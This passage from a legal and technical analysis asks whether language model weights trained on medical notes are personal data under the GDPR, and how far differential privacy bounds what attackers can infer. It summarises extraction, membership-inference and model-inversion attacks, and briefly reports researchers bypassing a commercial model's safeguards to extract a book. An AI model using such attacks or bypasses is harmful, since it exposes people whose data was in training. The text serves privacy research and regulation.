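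According to the CNIL, developers can build a non-anonymous model into a system with filters and access controls, and the use of that system may then fall outside the GDPR. This applies only if nobody can access the model itself by reasonably likely means. That condition rules out publishing the weights, so the option is of no use to the company.

It also explains what happens if a developer wrongly concludes that its model is anonymous. An extraction of personal data may be a data breach, which the developer may have to report within 72 hours, and the CNIL can require it to retrain or withdraw the model. The developer may escape liability if it carried out and documented a sufficient analysis, an unforeseeable advance then made the attack possible, and it responded properly. A proof of differential privacy would help, since it gives the developer a documented reason to expect protection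 against attacks not yet invented.

The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises many of the largest technology companies and asked for the Opinion, has published much less on the issue. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that it continued to regulate how these companies train generative models after the Opinion came out. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews five years of this work. Between 2021 and 2025 the DPC dealt with companies about some 180 AI products and services, according to its *Data Protection Commission publishes AI Insights Report* (2026). This supervision is voluntary, aims to find problems before a product reaches the market, and mostly ends in recommendations. The DPC grouped its observations under transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, with no heading for anonymity.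 Those subjects matter whether or not the finished model is anonymous, and the list would give little help to a developer looking for an example of a model that the DPC accepted as anonymous.

### Whether a method can guarantee a result

The best reason for judging each model separately is that the legal test concerns a result, while "trained with differential privacy" describes a method. That description fits both a run with ε = 0.1 for each patient, which gives every patient strong protection, and a run with ε = 100 for each sentence, which guarantees practically nothing. The authority also cannot tell from it whether the software worked. Regulators have seen respectable methods fail before. Netflix altered some of the ratings in its dataset before publishing it, yet researchers found that eight ratings with approximate dates were enough to single out 99% of the records.

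Defenders of the mathematical view can reply that Netflix added noise without proving anything about its effect. Differential privacy is a method only in the sense that a developer has to do something to achieve it. Once the developer states ε, δ and the privacy unit, the definition limits the probability of any particular result, including those that worry the EDPB.

Suppose a patient has a random twelve-digit insurance number that appears only in her own notes, and the privacy unit is the patient. An attacker has a program that searches the model's weights and outputs one guess at the number. If the company had trained the model without her notes, the guess would be right with a probability of one in a trillion. With her notes, the probability is at most e^ε times that, plus δ. Even at ε = 8, the first term is only about three in a billion. If δ is one in ten million, the total is slightly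 more than one in ten million. This limits the EDPB's first likelihood, that of direct extraction, and also its second, that of obtaining personal data through queries, because querying a model is a computation on its weights.

The reply works less well for facts that an attacker could guess. If the chance of guessing the patient's diagnosis without her notes is 1%, multiplying it by e^8 gives a limit far above 100%, which rules nothing out. At ε = 0.1 the limit is about 1.1%. A guarantee that is convincing for an insurance number can therefore be useless for a diagnosis. Somebody has to decide whether the limit is low enough given the data, the budget and the unit, which is the case-by-case assessment that the regulators want. With differential privacy, the authority can spend less time on that assessment guessing what future attackers might do with the file, and more time examining the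 numbers and the software behind them.

The regulators' demand for attack tests also makes sense on this view. According to CNIL's *PANAME* (2025), which announced a French project to build a model-testing tool, the Opinion very often requires a developer to demonstrate resistance to attacks. Suppose a tester recovers the insurance number from the company's weights. The company could answer that its proof made this almost impossible, but the authority would sensibly conclude that the proof did not describe what the software had done. One such attack would outweigh the guarantee, while a failed attack would be much weaker evidence because the tester may have chosen a poor method.

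## The case that model weights hold no personal data at all

Some lawyers and regulators have argued that the company needs neither a privacy budget nor an assessment of its particular model. In their view, the weights of a language model describe how pieces of words tend to follow one another and contain nothing about any patient, however the company trained it. If so, differential privacy makes no difference to the legal status of the weights. *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a 2024 discussion paper by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (HmbBfDI), is the main statement of this view. The HmbBfDI has since stopped applying it, but others still support it.

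### Tokens, weights and the missing link to a person

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word, and replaces each with a number. A typical model uses tens of thousands of different tokens. HmbBfDI's example is the sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"), which a common program splits into "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. The same tokens occur in unrelated words, such as "gel" in "gelb" ("yellow").

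Training adjusts the weights to reflect which tokens tend to follow which others in a given context. According to HmbBfDI, the model therefore does not contain the name Mia Müller. The weights only make "ller" a more likely continuation of "Mü" in some contexts than "he", which would give "Mühe" (effort). That tendency reflects the language of the whole training set, and a model that outputs the name generates it anew.

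The legal argument depends on the words "relating to" in Article 4(1). HmbBfDI reviews what the CJEU has treated as personal data, including IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each points to a particular person or to something of theirs, whereas a token or a weight does not. HmbBfDI concludes that the weights fall outside the definition, so there is no need to ask what means of identification are reasonably likely to be used.

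The paper also explains why successful extraction of training text might not change this. The output may match the training data by coincidence, and checking whether it does requires the original data, which developers rarely publish in full. The CJEU disregards means of identification that the law prohibits or that take disproportionate effort, and HmbBfDI suggests that extraction attacks could fall into either category.

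Even on this view, the GDPR, including patients' rights, still applies to the training. HmbBfDI advised developers who fine-tune a model (train an existing model further on specialised text) to use as little personal data as possible. It also held that people could ask to access, correct or erase personal data in a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but could make no such demands about the weights. In its view, unlawful training would not affect the lawfulness of using the model later.

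### Why the argument from tokens is not enough

A hospital database is personal data because of how its bytes are arranged, even though no single byte reveals anything about a patient. Suppose a model correctly completes "Mia Müller, born on 3 May 1961, was diagnosed with", and could not have done so without training on her notes. The weights together then link her to a diagnosis, although no single weight does. HmbBfDI replies that training turns such links into general patterns. That is often true, but it has to be established for the model in question, because storing text as tokens does not guarantee it. The EDPB takes this case-by-case approach when it says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters.

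HmbBfDI also rejects a comparison with encryption, arguing that no key can restore all the training data. But the GDPR protects each piece of information about a person, so recovering one diagnosis would be enough to show that the weights hold personal data. And an attacker who recovered a patient's random twelve-digit insurance number could not plausibly have done so by coincidence.

Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018), in *Algorithms that remember*, had already argued that some models are personal data. For example, an insurer might hold a file on its customers and obtain a model trained on hospital records that include some of them. In a model inversion attack, the insurer combines what it knows about a customer with the model's outputs to estimate something that only the hospital recorded. The estimates may be imprecise, but they are more accurate for people whose records were in the training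 data than for others. Membership inference shows only who was in the training data, but that can reveal a diagnosis if everyone in it had dementia.

Veale and colleagues compare a model vulnerable to inversion with pseudonymised data, which the GDPR treats as personal. In this comparison, the model is the coded records and the insurer's file is the key. They rely on two CJEU judgments. In *Breyer*, on IP addresses, the court accepted that data can be personal even when another party holds the information needed to identify someone. In *Nowak*, on exam answers, it read "any information" broadly, and they think this reading covers the fact that someone was in a training set.

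Hamburg cites the same judgments to support the opposite conclusion, because it considers what a token or weight means by itself, while Veale and colleagues consider what someone could do with the whole model. Article 4(1) covers people who can be identified "directly or indirectly", which fits Veale and colleagues' approach better.

Veale and colleagues' argument applies only to models on which the attacks work. In 2018 they knew of no attacks outside research, and they warned against overstating how well the attacks would work in practice. They identified differential privacy as the most common defence against inversion. *Governing machine learning models*, an academic reply, disputes their conclusion and criticises the courts for widening the definition of personal data.

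### What extraction attacks have recovered

Researchers have since recovered long passages from models trained without differential privacy. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues gave open-weight models short passages from books and calculated how likely each model was to continue with exactly the next 50 tokens. For 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50% chance of doing so. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the figure was 0.13%. In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported attacks on commercial models that outsiders can only query. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 96% of the Harry Potter book almost word for word after they bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 reproduced about 4%.

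These results show that weights sometimes contain more than general patterns of language, but they are much weaker evidence that weights contain data about ordinary people. Famous books appear online in many copies and quotations, so their sentences recur many times in training data, whereas a private individual's address may appear only once. Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), officials at Germany's federal data protection authority, note in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* that many studies measured memorisation in general, not memorisation of personal data.

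Researchers have recovered personal data too, including contact details. A 2023 attack on ChatGPT extracted more than 10,000 passages of training text for about $200 in queries. The HmbBfDI objected that this figure left out the researchers' expertise, their time and the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of other text. Researchers need that comparison to count memorised passages, but a neighbour who already knows most of a patient's history could check an output against that knowledge instead.

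A rough calculation shows why results for large general models may not carry over to the company's generator. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a critique of treating models as copies, cites an estimate by Morris and colleagues that language models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. According to Bortnikov and Gosten, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At that rate, the model could store less than a fiftieth of a bit per token, so it could have stored only a small part of its training text.

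Now suppose the company trains a model with one billion parameters on 300,000 notes of 400 tokens each. The same estimate gives a capacity of 30 bits per token, and 16 bits are enough to identify any token in a vocabulary of 65,000. The model would therefore have enough capacity to store every note in full. Training would not necessarily make it do so, but the company could not argue that the model is too small to memorize individual patients' notes.

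The legal test also protects atypical patients. In a response to a consultation by the federal authority, the law professor Paulina Jo Pesch (2025, *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*) argues that pre-trained language models are personal data because someone is likely to identify at least some of the people in the training set. Nobody knows how many people could be identified. She accepts that a model could count as anonymous even if some data can be extracted, provided that identification is not reasonably likely. For a fine-tuned model, she would focus on the specialised data, which in the company's case are the notes.

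### Hamburg's change of position

Not all German authorities shared Hamburg's view. In October 2024 the Baden-Württemberg authority wrote that a person may be identifiable from the numbers used to code data, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*.

In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne heard the Hamburg commissioner in a case about Meta's plan to train models on Facebook and Instagram posts. The official minutes do not record what he said, but Pesch reports in *AI hot mess* that two attendees, one of them involved on the claimant's side, said he had abandoned the view that language models are not personal data. Five days later, his office (HmbBfDI) told users in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that training data are "irrevocably incorporated" into models. This suggests that he changed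 his mind, but it does not settle whether models are legally personal data, since data can influence weights without making anyone identifiable.

HmbBfDI's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025* (2026), is clearer, stating that Opinion 28/2024, which Hamburg helped to draft, replaces the Hamburg theses and that the authority now applies the Opinion. The report still concentrates on safeguards in the systems built around models. For example, the authority approved a text assistant for public officials because filters and instructions limited the risk of extraction enough for internal use by a restricted group. That reasoning does not extend to weights that anyone can download.

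The view that language models are always anonymous still has supporters. Bortnikov and Gosten analysed 30 consultation responses and found that a sixth held this view, a sixth held that models are never anonymous, and the rest held that it depends on the risk. More than half of the responses came from businesses, so they are a poor guide to legal opinion overall. Some respondents thought the extraction risk was low because only public figures were affected. Even if that were true of models trained on the web, it would not help a company that trains a model on the medical notes of private individuals.

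### Two copyright rulings

In November 2025 two courts decided whether model weights contain copies of the works used in training. GEMA, a German music collecting society, had sued OpenAI in the Munich Regional Court over the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI's defence resembled the argument in the Hamburg paper. OpenAI argued that the parameters reflect patterns across the whole training set, that no identifiable set of data embodies the lyrics, and that the probability of a particular sequence of words arises only when the model processes a prompt (LG München I, 2025).

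The court ruled largely for GEMA. According to the headnotes in LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a court can establish memorisation by comparing the original with the output of a simple prompt. The law firm CMS reports that the judges considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters. The ruling is not final, and the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists it as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. In July 2026 the Munich Regional Court also ruled against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which lose some detail but still contain the picture or song.

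The High Court in London took a different view in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided a week before the OpenAI judgment. Getty argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument because the weights did not store or reproduce the photographs and never had. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

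The two courts had different evidence. The Munich judges could compare the chatbot's answers with the lyrics, while in the London case Getty had dropped its claims about the generator's output before judgment. The London ruling therefore gives little support to the idea that a model that reproduces its training data contains none of it.

*Lost in (incidental) memorization* objects that a model does not necessarily store a text it can reproduce, and that the Munich court relied on fragments as short as a 25-word chorus. This objection is weaker in data protection law, where the EDPB asks whether someone can obtain information about a person from the model by means reasonably likely to be used.

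Copyright also protects an author's expression rather than information about people, so a model that reveals a patient's diagnosis in new words may copy no protected text and still disclose personal data. Conversely, a model might reproduce a paragraph from a doctor's note that identifies nobody. GEMA had to prove its case for nine songs, whereas the company has to show that the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every patient. Neither court was interpreting the GDPR. The Munich court did dismiss a claim that misattributing altered lyrics to the songwriters violated their personality rights (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025), but those rights are separate from data protection.

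### How much differential privacy has to prove

If Hamburg's argument from tokens were correct, the company could publish a model trained without differential privacy. Someone who accepts only the argument about disproportionate effort would have to consider how much effort attacks take now and how much they are likely to take later. Differential privacy would strengthen the company's case under that second argument, because its bound still holds when attacks become easier.

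The extraction results are good grounds for rejecting both arguments. Anyone who rejects them needs a positive reason to believe that nobody can recover a patient's information from the weights. Differential privacy can provide one, but only if the privacy budget is small enough and covers everything about each patient. The Munich court's reasoning lends this some support. If a text counts as present in a model because someone can extract it, then a proof that almost nothing specific to a patient can be extracted is evidence that the model does not contain her data. The proof does not cover conclusions about her drawn from other people's notes.

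## Whether the legal idea of inference matches differential privacy

Differential privacy still lets people draw conclusions about a patient from other patients' notes, as with the drug that damages the liver. If the law treated every such conclusion as information the model holds about the patient, no useful medical model could be anonymous, however small its privacy budget. The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 address this problem in one of their three criteria for anonymity.

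### The three criteria

The EDPB defines a record as all the information in a dataset known to concern the same person. Data meet the No Record Isolation criterion if no combination of values in them is unique to one person. A table with only one 91-year-old man from a particular village would fail this criterion. According to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), data meet the No Linkage criterion if nobody can link a record in them to a record elsewhere that certainly or very probably concerns the same person. Data meet the No Inference criterion if nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from them.

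Data that meet all three criteria count as anonymous, but data that fail one are not automatically personal. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) cites an example from the guidelines in which a record is unique but the organisation holding it cannot identify the person. The EDPB therefore distinguishes isolating a record within a dataset from singling out the person in the relevant context. *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (2026) contrasts this distinction with an older, broader use of "singling out".

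A file of weights has no rows to isolate or link. The EDPB treats AI models as data aggregated to represent correlations in the original information, and it is concerned that someone could prompt a model with what they already know about a person and learn something new. Its discussion of No Inference also covers attacks that extract training data from models. Brännvall and colleagues also regard inference as the main risk for trained models. If the company's model reproduced a real patient's note, that note would be a record and could fail the other two criteria too, but someone would first have had to extract it from the weights.

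### When an inference is specific and meaningful

An inference is specific if it reveals something about one particular identified or identifiable person. To also be meaningful, it must be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, rely on the data under assessment, and be impossible to obtain from general knowledge or data about the population at large. The EDPB uses "the population at large" to mean any large group whose characteristics have been estimated from a sample, with no remaining connection to the individuals in it.

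The EDPB's simplest example is the statement "Green is a popular colour", from which someone might infer that Connor likes green. This conclusion is specific because it concerns Connor, but it is not meaningful because it comes from what people in general like. The statement therefore remains anonymous.

In another example, a bank finds from an anonymised dataset of old loans that people with a certain combination of attributes often fail to repay. It concludes that lending to a new applicant with those attributes, who was never in the dataset, would be risky. This conclusion affects the applicant's interests, but again the inference is not meaningful in the EDPB's sense, so the dataset can still meet the criterion.

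The bank's conclusion about the applicant is still personal data, and the bank must comply with the GDPR when using it. The same would be true if someone downloaded the company's model and used it to predict a named neighbour's liver disease, even if the model's weights were anonymous.

The loan example leaves out the harder case of a borrower whose own record was in the dataset. The EDPB would ideally have the controller trace how someone draws the inference. If that process is too opaque to trace, the controller can compare results with and without the person's records. If it has already deleted the original data, it can try to show that the inference could have come from general knowledge. Tracing a neural network's answer back to particular training records is rarely practical, so the comparison matters most for the controller.

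### The with-and-without comparison

In a footnote, the EDPB sets out the comparison in symbols. D is the original dataset, D′ is a copy without any data about a man called John Smith, and A is the anonymisation process. S is a property of John, such as whether he has diabetes. If an inference about S works the same way from A(D) and A(D′), it cannot depend on John's data, because D′ contains none.

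The definition of differential privacy also compares one procedure's output on D with its output on D′, although the guidelines never mention differential privacy. In the company's case, A is the training run, written as M in earlier formulas.

| | EDPB's comparison | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | D, and D′ without one person's records | D, and D′ without one privacy unit |
| What may change | Whether an inference about the person works | The probability of every possible output |
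| Permitted change | Not "significantly different" | At most a factor of e^ε, plus δ |
| Inferences that count | Those liable to affect the person's rights and interests | All |
| Who is covered | The person in question | Anyone, in any dataset |

The post-processing theorem connects the two columns. Let f be whatever method a downloader uses to decide from the weights whether John has diabetes. Then

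Pr[f(A(D)) = "diabetes"] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f(A(D′)) = "diabetes"] + δ

Suppose the method would label John diabetic in 20% of training runs that left out his notes. At ε = 0.1, it can do so in at most about 22% plus δ of the runs that include them. The bound applies to every method and every property, so the company does not have to guess which inferences people will try. The bound requires D′ to leave out everything about John, not just one of his notes, and whether D′ does so depends on the privacy unit.

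Under a second footnote, an inference counts if the data lead to a significantly different "posterior belief", meaning what someone believes after seeing the data. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, had already restated differential privacy in terms of posterior beliefs. With δ = 0, using one person's data can change the probability an attacker gives to any conclusion by at most e^ε − 1, or about 10.5 percentage points at ε = 0.1. They show that a similar guarantee holds with high probability for a positive δ if δ is smaller than about ε²/n. With n = 300,000 records and ε = 0.1, that limit is roughly one in 30 million.

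Kasiviswanathan and Smith also explain why they do not compare an attacker's beliefs before and after the release. An insurer that knew nothing about smoking and lung disease might read a study of the subject and raise Alice's premium because she smokes. Its belief about Alice would change greatly even if she had not taken part in the study. No useful release can pass a before-and-after test against every possible attacker. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) also objects that such a test counts general knowledge as a violation of privacy.

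The EDPB's footnote sets out a with-and-without test, which a useful model can pass, although the terms "prior belief" and "posterior belief" suggest a before-and-after test. The prior belief can include whatever someone could learn from A(D′). The insurer's starting point would therefore already include the study's findings, and only a further change due to Alice's own data would count.

The company could not realistically carry out the comparison by experiment for every patient. Training is random, so even two models trained on the same notes would differ. To isolate John's influence, the company would have to train many models with his notes and many without, then do the same for every other patient. A proof of differential privacy covers all the patients at once.

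### The argument over baseline inference

The EDPB and the designers of differential privacy both exempt conclusions that do not depend on the person's own data. Some researchers think this exempts too much. Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, examine "non-independent reasoning", which means learning about one record from others that follow the same pattern. They argue that such reasoning can disclose private information when it is accurate, although differential privacy does not count it as a violation. An insurer that correctly infers from the company's model that a woman has a disease can harm her just as much if her notes were never in the training data.

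The issue came up publicly when the Census Bureau planned to use differential privacy for the 2020 US census. Kenny and colleagues tested a demonstration version of the data by predicting the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and where they lived. Their predictions were about as accurate as those from the less protected 2010 data, and they concluded that the new method might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021) that the predictions expressed a relationship between names, places and ethnicity, and would change if a person moved house. They wrote that calling this a privacy violation would "define science to be a privacy attack".

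Leaving out a person's records does not prevent this kind of harm, so it makes little sense to attribute it to the dataset. The EDPB's approach leaves the harm to the rules on use. The insurer's prediction is personal data about the woman, so the insurer must justify making and using it. These rules protect her only if someone enforces them against the insurer, which may be difficult when anyone can download the model.

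The choice of baseline can also decide whether an attack looks serious. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2025) gives the example of an attack that predicts people's sex with 98% accuracy from a dataset of professions. If the targets are all construction workers and 98% of construction workers are men, the attack reveals nothing about any individual. The paper finds the same problem in a well-known attack on a model that predicts doses of the drug warfarin. The original study reported a 22% improvement in precision over a crude baseline, but it was only 3% over the results for patients outside the training data.

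Researchers reassessed the evidence about the 2010 census in the same way. In 2019 John Abowd of the Census Bureau reported that an attack on the published tables could correctly re-identify 17% of the population. Ruggles and Van Riper then showed that assigning attributes at random from national statistics reconstructed records about as well. Francis found that guessing the majority race or ethnicity of each census block beat the Bureau's later figures for inferring race. In a revised analysis published in 2023, Abowd and colleagues excluded people who belonged to the majority in their block and could still infer race or ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population, or close to a million people.

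A proper baseline can therefore remove most of an alarming result and still leave a small group of people who are really exposed, whom an average would hide. Francis and Wagner designed a measure that separately assesses the predictions an attacker is most confident about. In their experiments on moderately anonymised data, it detected a risk in more than a quarter of the attacks where the earlier method had found none. This matters because the EDPB's test, like the bound in differential privacy, has to hold for every person.

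### Differences between the two tests

The EDPB describes the permitted change in three slightly inconsistent ways. In the main text, the test is whether someone can draw the inference only from the version with the person's records. In one footnote, it is whether the inference works "in the same way" from both versions, and in another, whether the resulting beliefs are "significantly different". If "in the same way" meant identically, only ε = 0 would pass, and the model would have learned nothing. "Significantly different" is more workable, but the EDPB gives no numerical threshold for it. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set values for the privacy parameters, and they suggest that the right values may depend on the context of the release.

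The guidelines offer a hint by saying that a belief matters if "an action could turn" on it. Elsewhere the EDPB says that an attack must give enough confidence for someone to distinguish people and treat them differently. In its example, an attacker infers the salaries of everyone in a large organisation but gets only one right with significant confidence and cannot tell which, so No Inference is not violated.

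The attacker's final confidence matters to the EDPB, whereas differential privacy limits only how much that confidence changes. If a model raises the estimated chance that a patient has a rare disease from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000, the estimate triples but still gives nobody much reason to act on it. An increase from 40% to 60% is a factor of only 1.5 but could lose her a job. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) argues that the change is the better guide for someone deciding whether to release data, because the final belief also reflects what the attacker already thought. The guidelines seem to require both the change, to show whether the model is responsible for the belief, and the final confidence, to show whether the belief is strong enough to matter.

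Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about a patient's favourite colour as strictly as what it reveals about her HIV status, because its definition has no term for the effect on her rights and interests. For the most part this gives patients more protection than the law requires. If an employer rejects her because of something the model produced, that decision is also computed from the weights, so including her notes in the training data can raise the probability of rejection by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. But the formula does not set how large an increase is acceptable, and a regulator may well accept a smaller one for HIV status than for a favourite colour.

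Being in a dataset can itself be sensitive, as with the dementia patients in Veale and colleagues' example. The EDPB describes a supposedly anonymous dataset about a rowing club, from which someone works out that Alex was in the original data and so belongs to the club. General knowledge seldom shows whose records a company used, so an attack that reliably identifies people in the dataset will nearly always depend on their data.

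Differential privacy directly limits how confidently an attacker can infer that a person was in the data. If δ = 0, Bayes' rule implies that seeing the output can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε. An attacker who starts at 50% can reach at most about 52.5% at ε = 0.1 and 73% at ε = 1. At ε = 8 the limit is above 99.9%, so the guarantee offers no practical protection.

The two tests may give different results when the attacker already knows that someone is in the data. Suppose a patient has told a neighbour that the company used her notes, but not which clinic they came from. The model makes it obvious that all its training notes came from a dementia clinic, so the neighbour concludes that the patient has dementia. Differential privacy permits this conclusion at any ε, because the other patients' notes reveal what kind of clinic it was and the neighbour would have concluded the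 same from a model trained without her notes.

It is less clear that the EDPB would. Its footnote assumes that D′ represents the population at large, and the patients of a dementia clinic do not. In another of its examples, a chart counts diagnoses by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Someone who knows these details about a person, and that the person is in the data, can still infer the diagnosis. If twenty people in one group all have the same diagnosis, removing one leaves nineteen and the inference still works. The EDPB does not explain how this example fits with its comparison. A company that trains on notes from a single specialised clinic could therefore have a very small privacy budget and still face an objection under No Inference. The objection would be much weaker for notes from a general hospital, where being a patient reveals little about a person's health.

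### Predicate singling out

Recital 26 names singling out as one way to identify a person. Cohen and Nissim (2020), in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, turned this idea into a mathematical test, which later supported Ganev and De Cristofaro's claim that differential privacy addresses the risk of singling out. In the test, an attacker sees the published output and writes a description, or predicate, that each person in the original dataset either fits or does not. The description isolates someone if exactly one person in the dataset fits it.

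A description can isolate one person by luck. In a dataset of 365 randomly chosen people, "born on 15 March" fits exactly one of them about 37% of the time, even if the attacker has seen no output. A description that fits a random person with probability w isolates someone among n people by chance with probability n · w · (1 − w)^(n−1). For a very detailed description, with w at one in a billion, that probability is about three in 10,000 among 300,000 people. Cohen and Nissim call it predicate singling out when an attacker uses the output to isolate people with such narrow descriptions far more often than would happen by chance.

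Differential privacy prevents this. Suppose the attacker uses the output to write a description. If the company had replaced one person in the data with a random member of the population before running the procedure, the original person would have had no influence on the description and would fit it with probability w. Under differential privacy, the probability that this person fits the description when their data is used is therefore at most e^ε · w + δ. For n people, the chance of isolating anyone is at most n times that. In the example above, with ε = 1 and δ at one in a billion, this bound is about 11 in 10,000.

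An older technique, k-anonymity, fails the test. It makes the details in a table less precise until at least k people share every published combination. Suppose k is 5 and the table describes a group of five women by age band, district and so many other details that hardly anyone else in the country fits. The attacker adds a condition that a fifth of all people meet, such as a birthday within a particular 73-day period. With probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%, exactly one of the five women meets it. The combined description is so narrow that it would almost never isolate anyone by chance alone. Some versions of the technique are worse because they sort the records and publish the lowest and highest values in each group, which are real people's values.

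In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party concluded that singling out is no longer a risk with k-anonymity, but only that it "may not" be a risk with differential privacy. Cohen and Nissim urged regulators to revisit both conclusions, but k-anonymity still has defenders. In *Anonymous in Name Only*, Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) criticise the European Commission for rejecting k-anonymity when it set rules for sharing Google search data. They call k-anonymity a formal guarantee because no record in the published data is unique and an attacker who tries to match a known person to a record succeeds with probability at most 1/k.

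The two groups describe different attacks. Sánchez and colleagues consider an attacker who tries to find a known person in the published table, while Cohen and Nissim ask whether the table helps an attacker write a description that fits exactly one person in the original data. The attacker in the birthday example does not learn who the woman is or whether the guess worked, so the attack might not meet the EDPB's requirement of confidence. The EDPB's new wording also favours k-anonymity on this narrow point, because No Record Isolation concerns unique combinations in the published data, and a table that is k-anonymous across every attribute has none. No Inference would be harder to meet for a table that publishes real people's values at the edges of each group.

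Cohen and Nissim treat resistance to predicate singling out as necessary but not sufficient for anonymity. Their test assumes that the people in the dataset are independent random draws from a population and that the attacker knows nothing about the dataset beyond the output. It does not cover linkage or inference. Several releases that each pass the test can also fail it together. For example, someone could publish the number of people born on 15 March, then how many of them smoke, how many have diabetes, and so on. If only one person has that birthday, each later count is 0 or 1, and together the counts reveal that person's record. Cohen and Nissim therefore recommend the test for ruling techniques out, not for approving them. Differential privacy is a stronger property because its guarantees combine across releases in a known way.

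Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, drop two of these assumptions. Their attacker knows every record except one and has a list of candidates for the missing one. According to *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025), assuming such an attacker is one of three established ways to separate what a person's data reveal from what is generally known. Kulynych and colleagues prove that a single formula bounds the attacker's success at singling out, attribute inference and reconstruction. The formula depends only on the privacy guarantee and on how often the attacker would succeed without the output.

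Their formula uses the full trade-off between an attacker's false alarms and missed detections, which contains more information than one pair of ε and δ. For the state-level data from the 2020 US census, published with ε at 10.6, a standard analysis gives a worst case in which an attacker gains more than 99 percentage points over the baseline. Their formula lowers that worst case to 52 points, and to much less for a rare disease. These figures come closer to what the EDPB's comparison requires, because they show how much a person's own data could add to what an attacker would know anyway. A regulator would still have to decide how large a gain is acceptable.

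## How small the privacy budget must be and whose data it covers

The company has to choose an ε and a δ, decide whose data they cover, and persuade an authority that the remaining likelihood of identifying a patient is insignificant. It has little official guidance, since Brännvall and colleagues know of no authority that has published a value for ε or δ.

### What epsilon means as a likelihood

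Suppose an attacker who has not yet seen the model thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that a patient's notes were in the training data. If δ is zero, examining the weights can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 2 the factor is about 7.4, so the odds can rise to 7.4 to 99, a probability of about 7%. The table gives the limits for other budgets. Its last column shows the starting probability from which the attacker's estimate can rise by the most percentage points.

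| ε | Limit when starting at 1% | Limit when starting at 50% | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% | 48.75% to 51.25% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% | 38% to 62% |
| 2 | 7% | 88% | 27% to 73% |
| 8 | 97% | 99.97% | 2% to 98% |

The last column is probably the most useful for a legal assessment, because the company cannot know what an attacker believes beforehand. At ε = 0.1, no attacker's confidence can rise by more than 2.5 percentage points. At ε = 1, an attacker can go from thinking that the patient was probably not in the data to thinking that she probably was. At ε = 8, the bound allows an attacker who was almost sure of one answer to become almost sure of the other.

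The guarantee also limits how often an attacker can be right across many attempts. Let TPR be the share of patients in the data whom the attacker correctly detects, and FPR the share of people outside it whom the attacker wrongly accuses. Rearranging two inequalities that Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal give for the attacker's errors produces

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ  and  TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − FPR)

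Both limits apply, so the lower one counts. An attacker who accepts a false alarm rate of 1% can correctly detect at most about 7.4% of the patients at ε = 2 and 99.97% at ε = 8. If the attacker can accept only one false alarm in 100,000, the limit at ε = 8 falls to about 3%. A large budget can therefore still restrict an attacker who needs to be almost certain before acting.

### Tighter conversions

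These formulas overstate the risk of most real training runs. A single run satisfies the definition for many pairs of ε and δ, because a larger ε allows a smaller δ, and reporting one pair leaves out the rest. Kulynych and colleagues use all the pairs. They write f(α) for the lowest rate of missed detections that any attacker can achieve with a false alarm rate of α. If an attacker would succeed with probability b without the model, they would succeed with probability at most 1 − f(b) with it.

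For one release with Gaussian noise, f(b) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − b) − μ). Here Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve up to a point, and μ measures how far one unit of data can shift the output relative to the noise. A long DP-SGD run often behaves much like one such release. With δ at one in 100,000, the two methods give these limits:

| Attacker's task | Method | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
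| Tell whether a patient was in the data, starting at 50% | ε and δ only | 73% | 88% | 99.97% |
| | Full curve | 55% | 60% | 80% |
| Guess a diagnosis that has a 1% chance of being right | ε and δ only | 2.7% | 7.4% | 99.97% |
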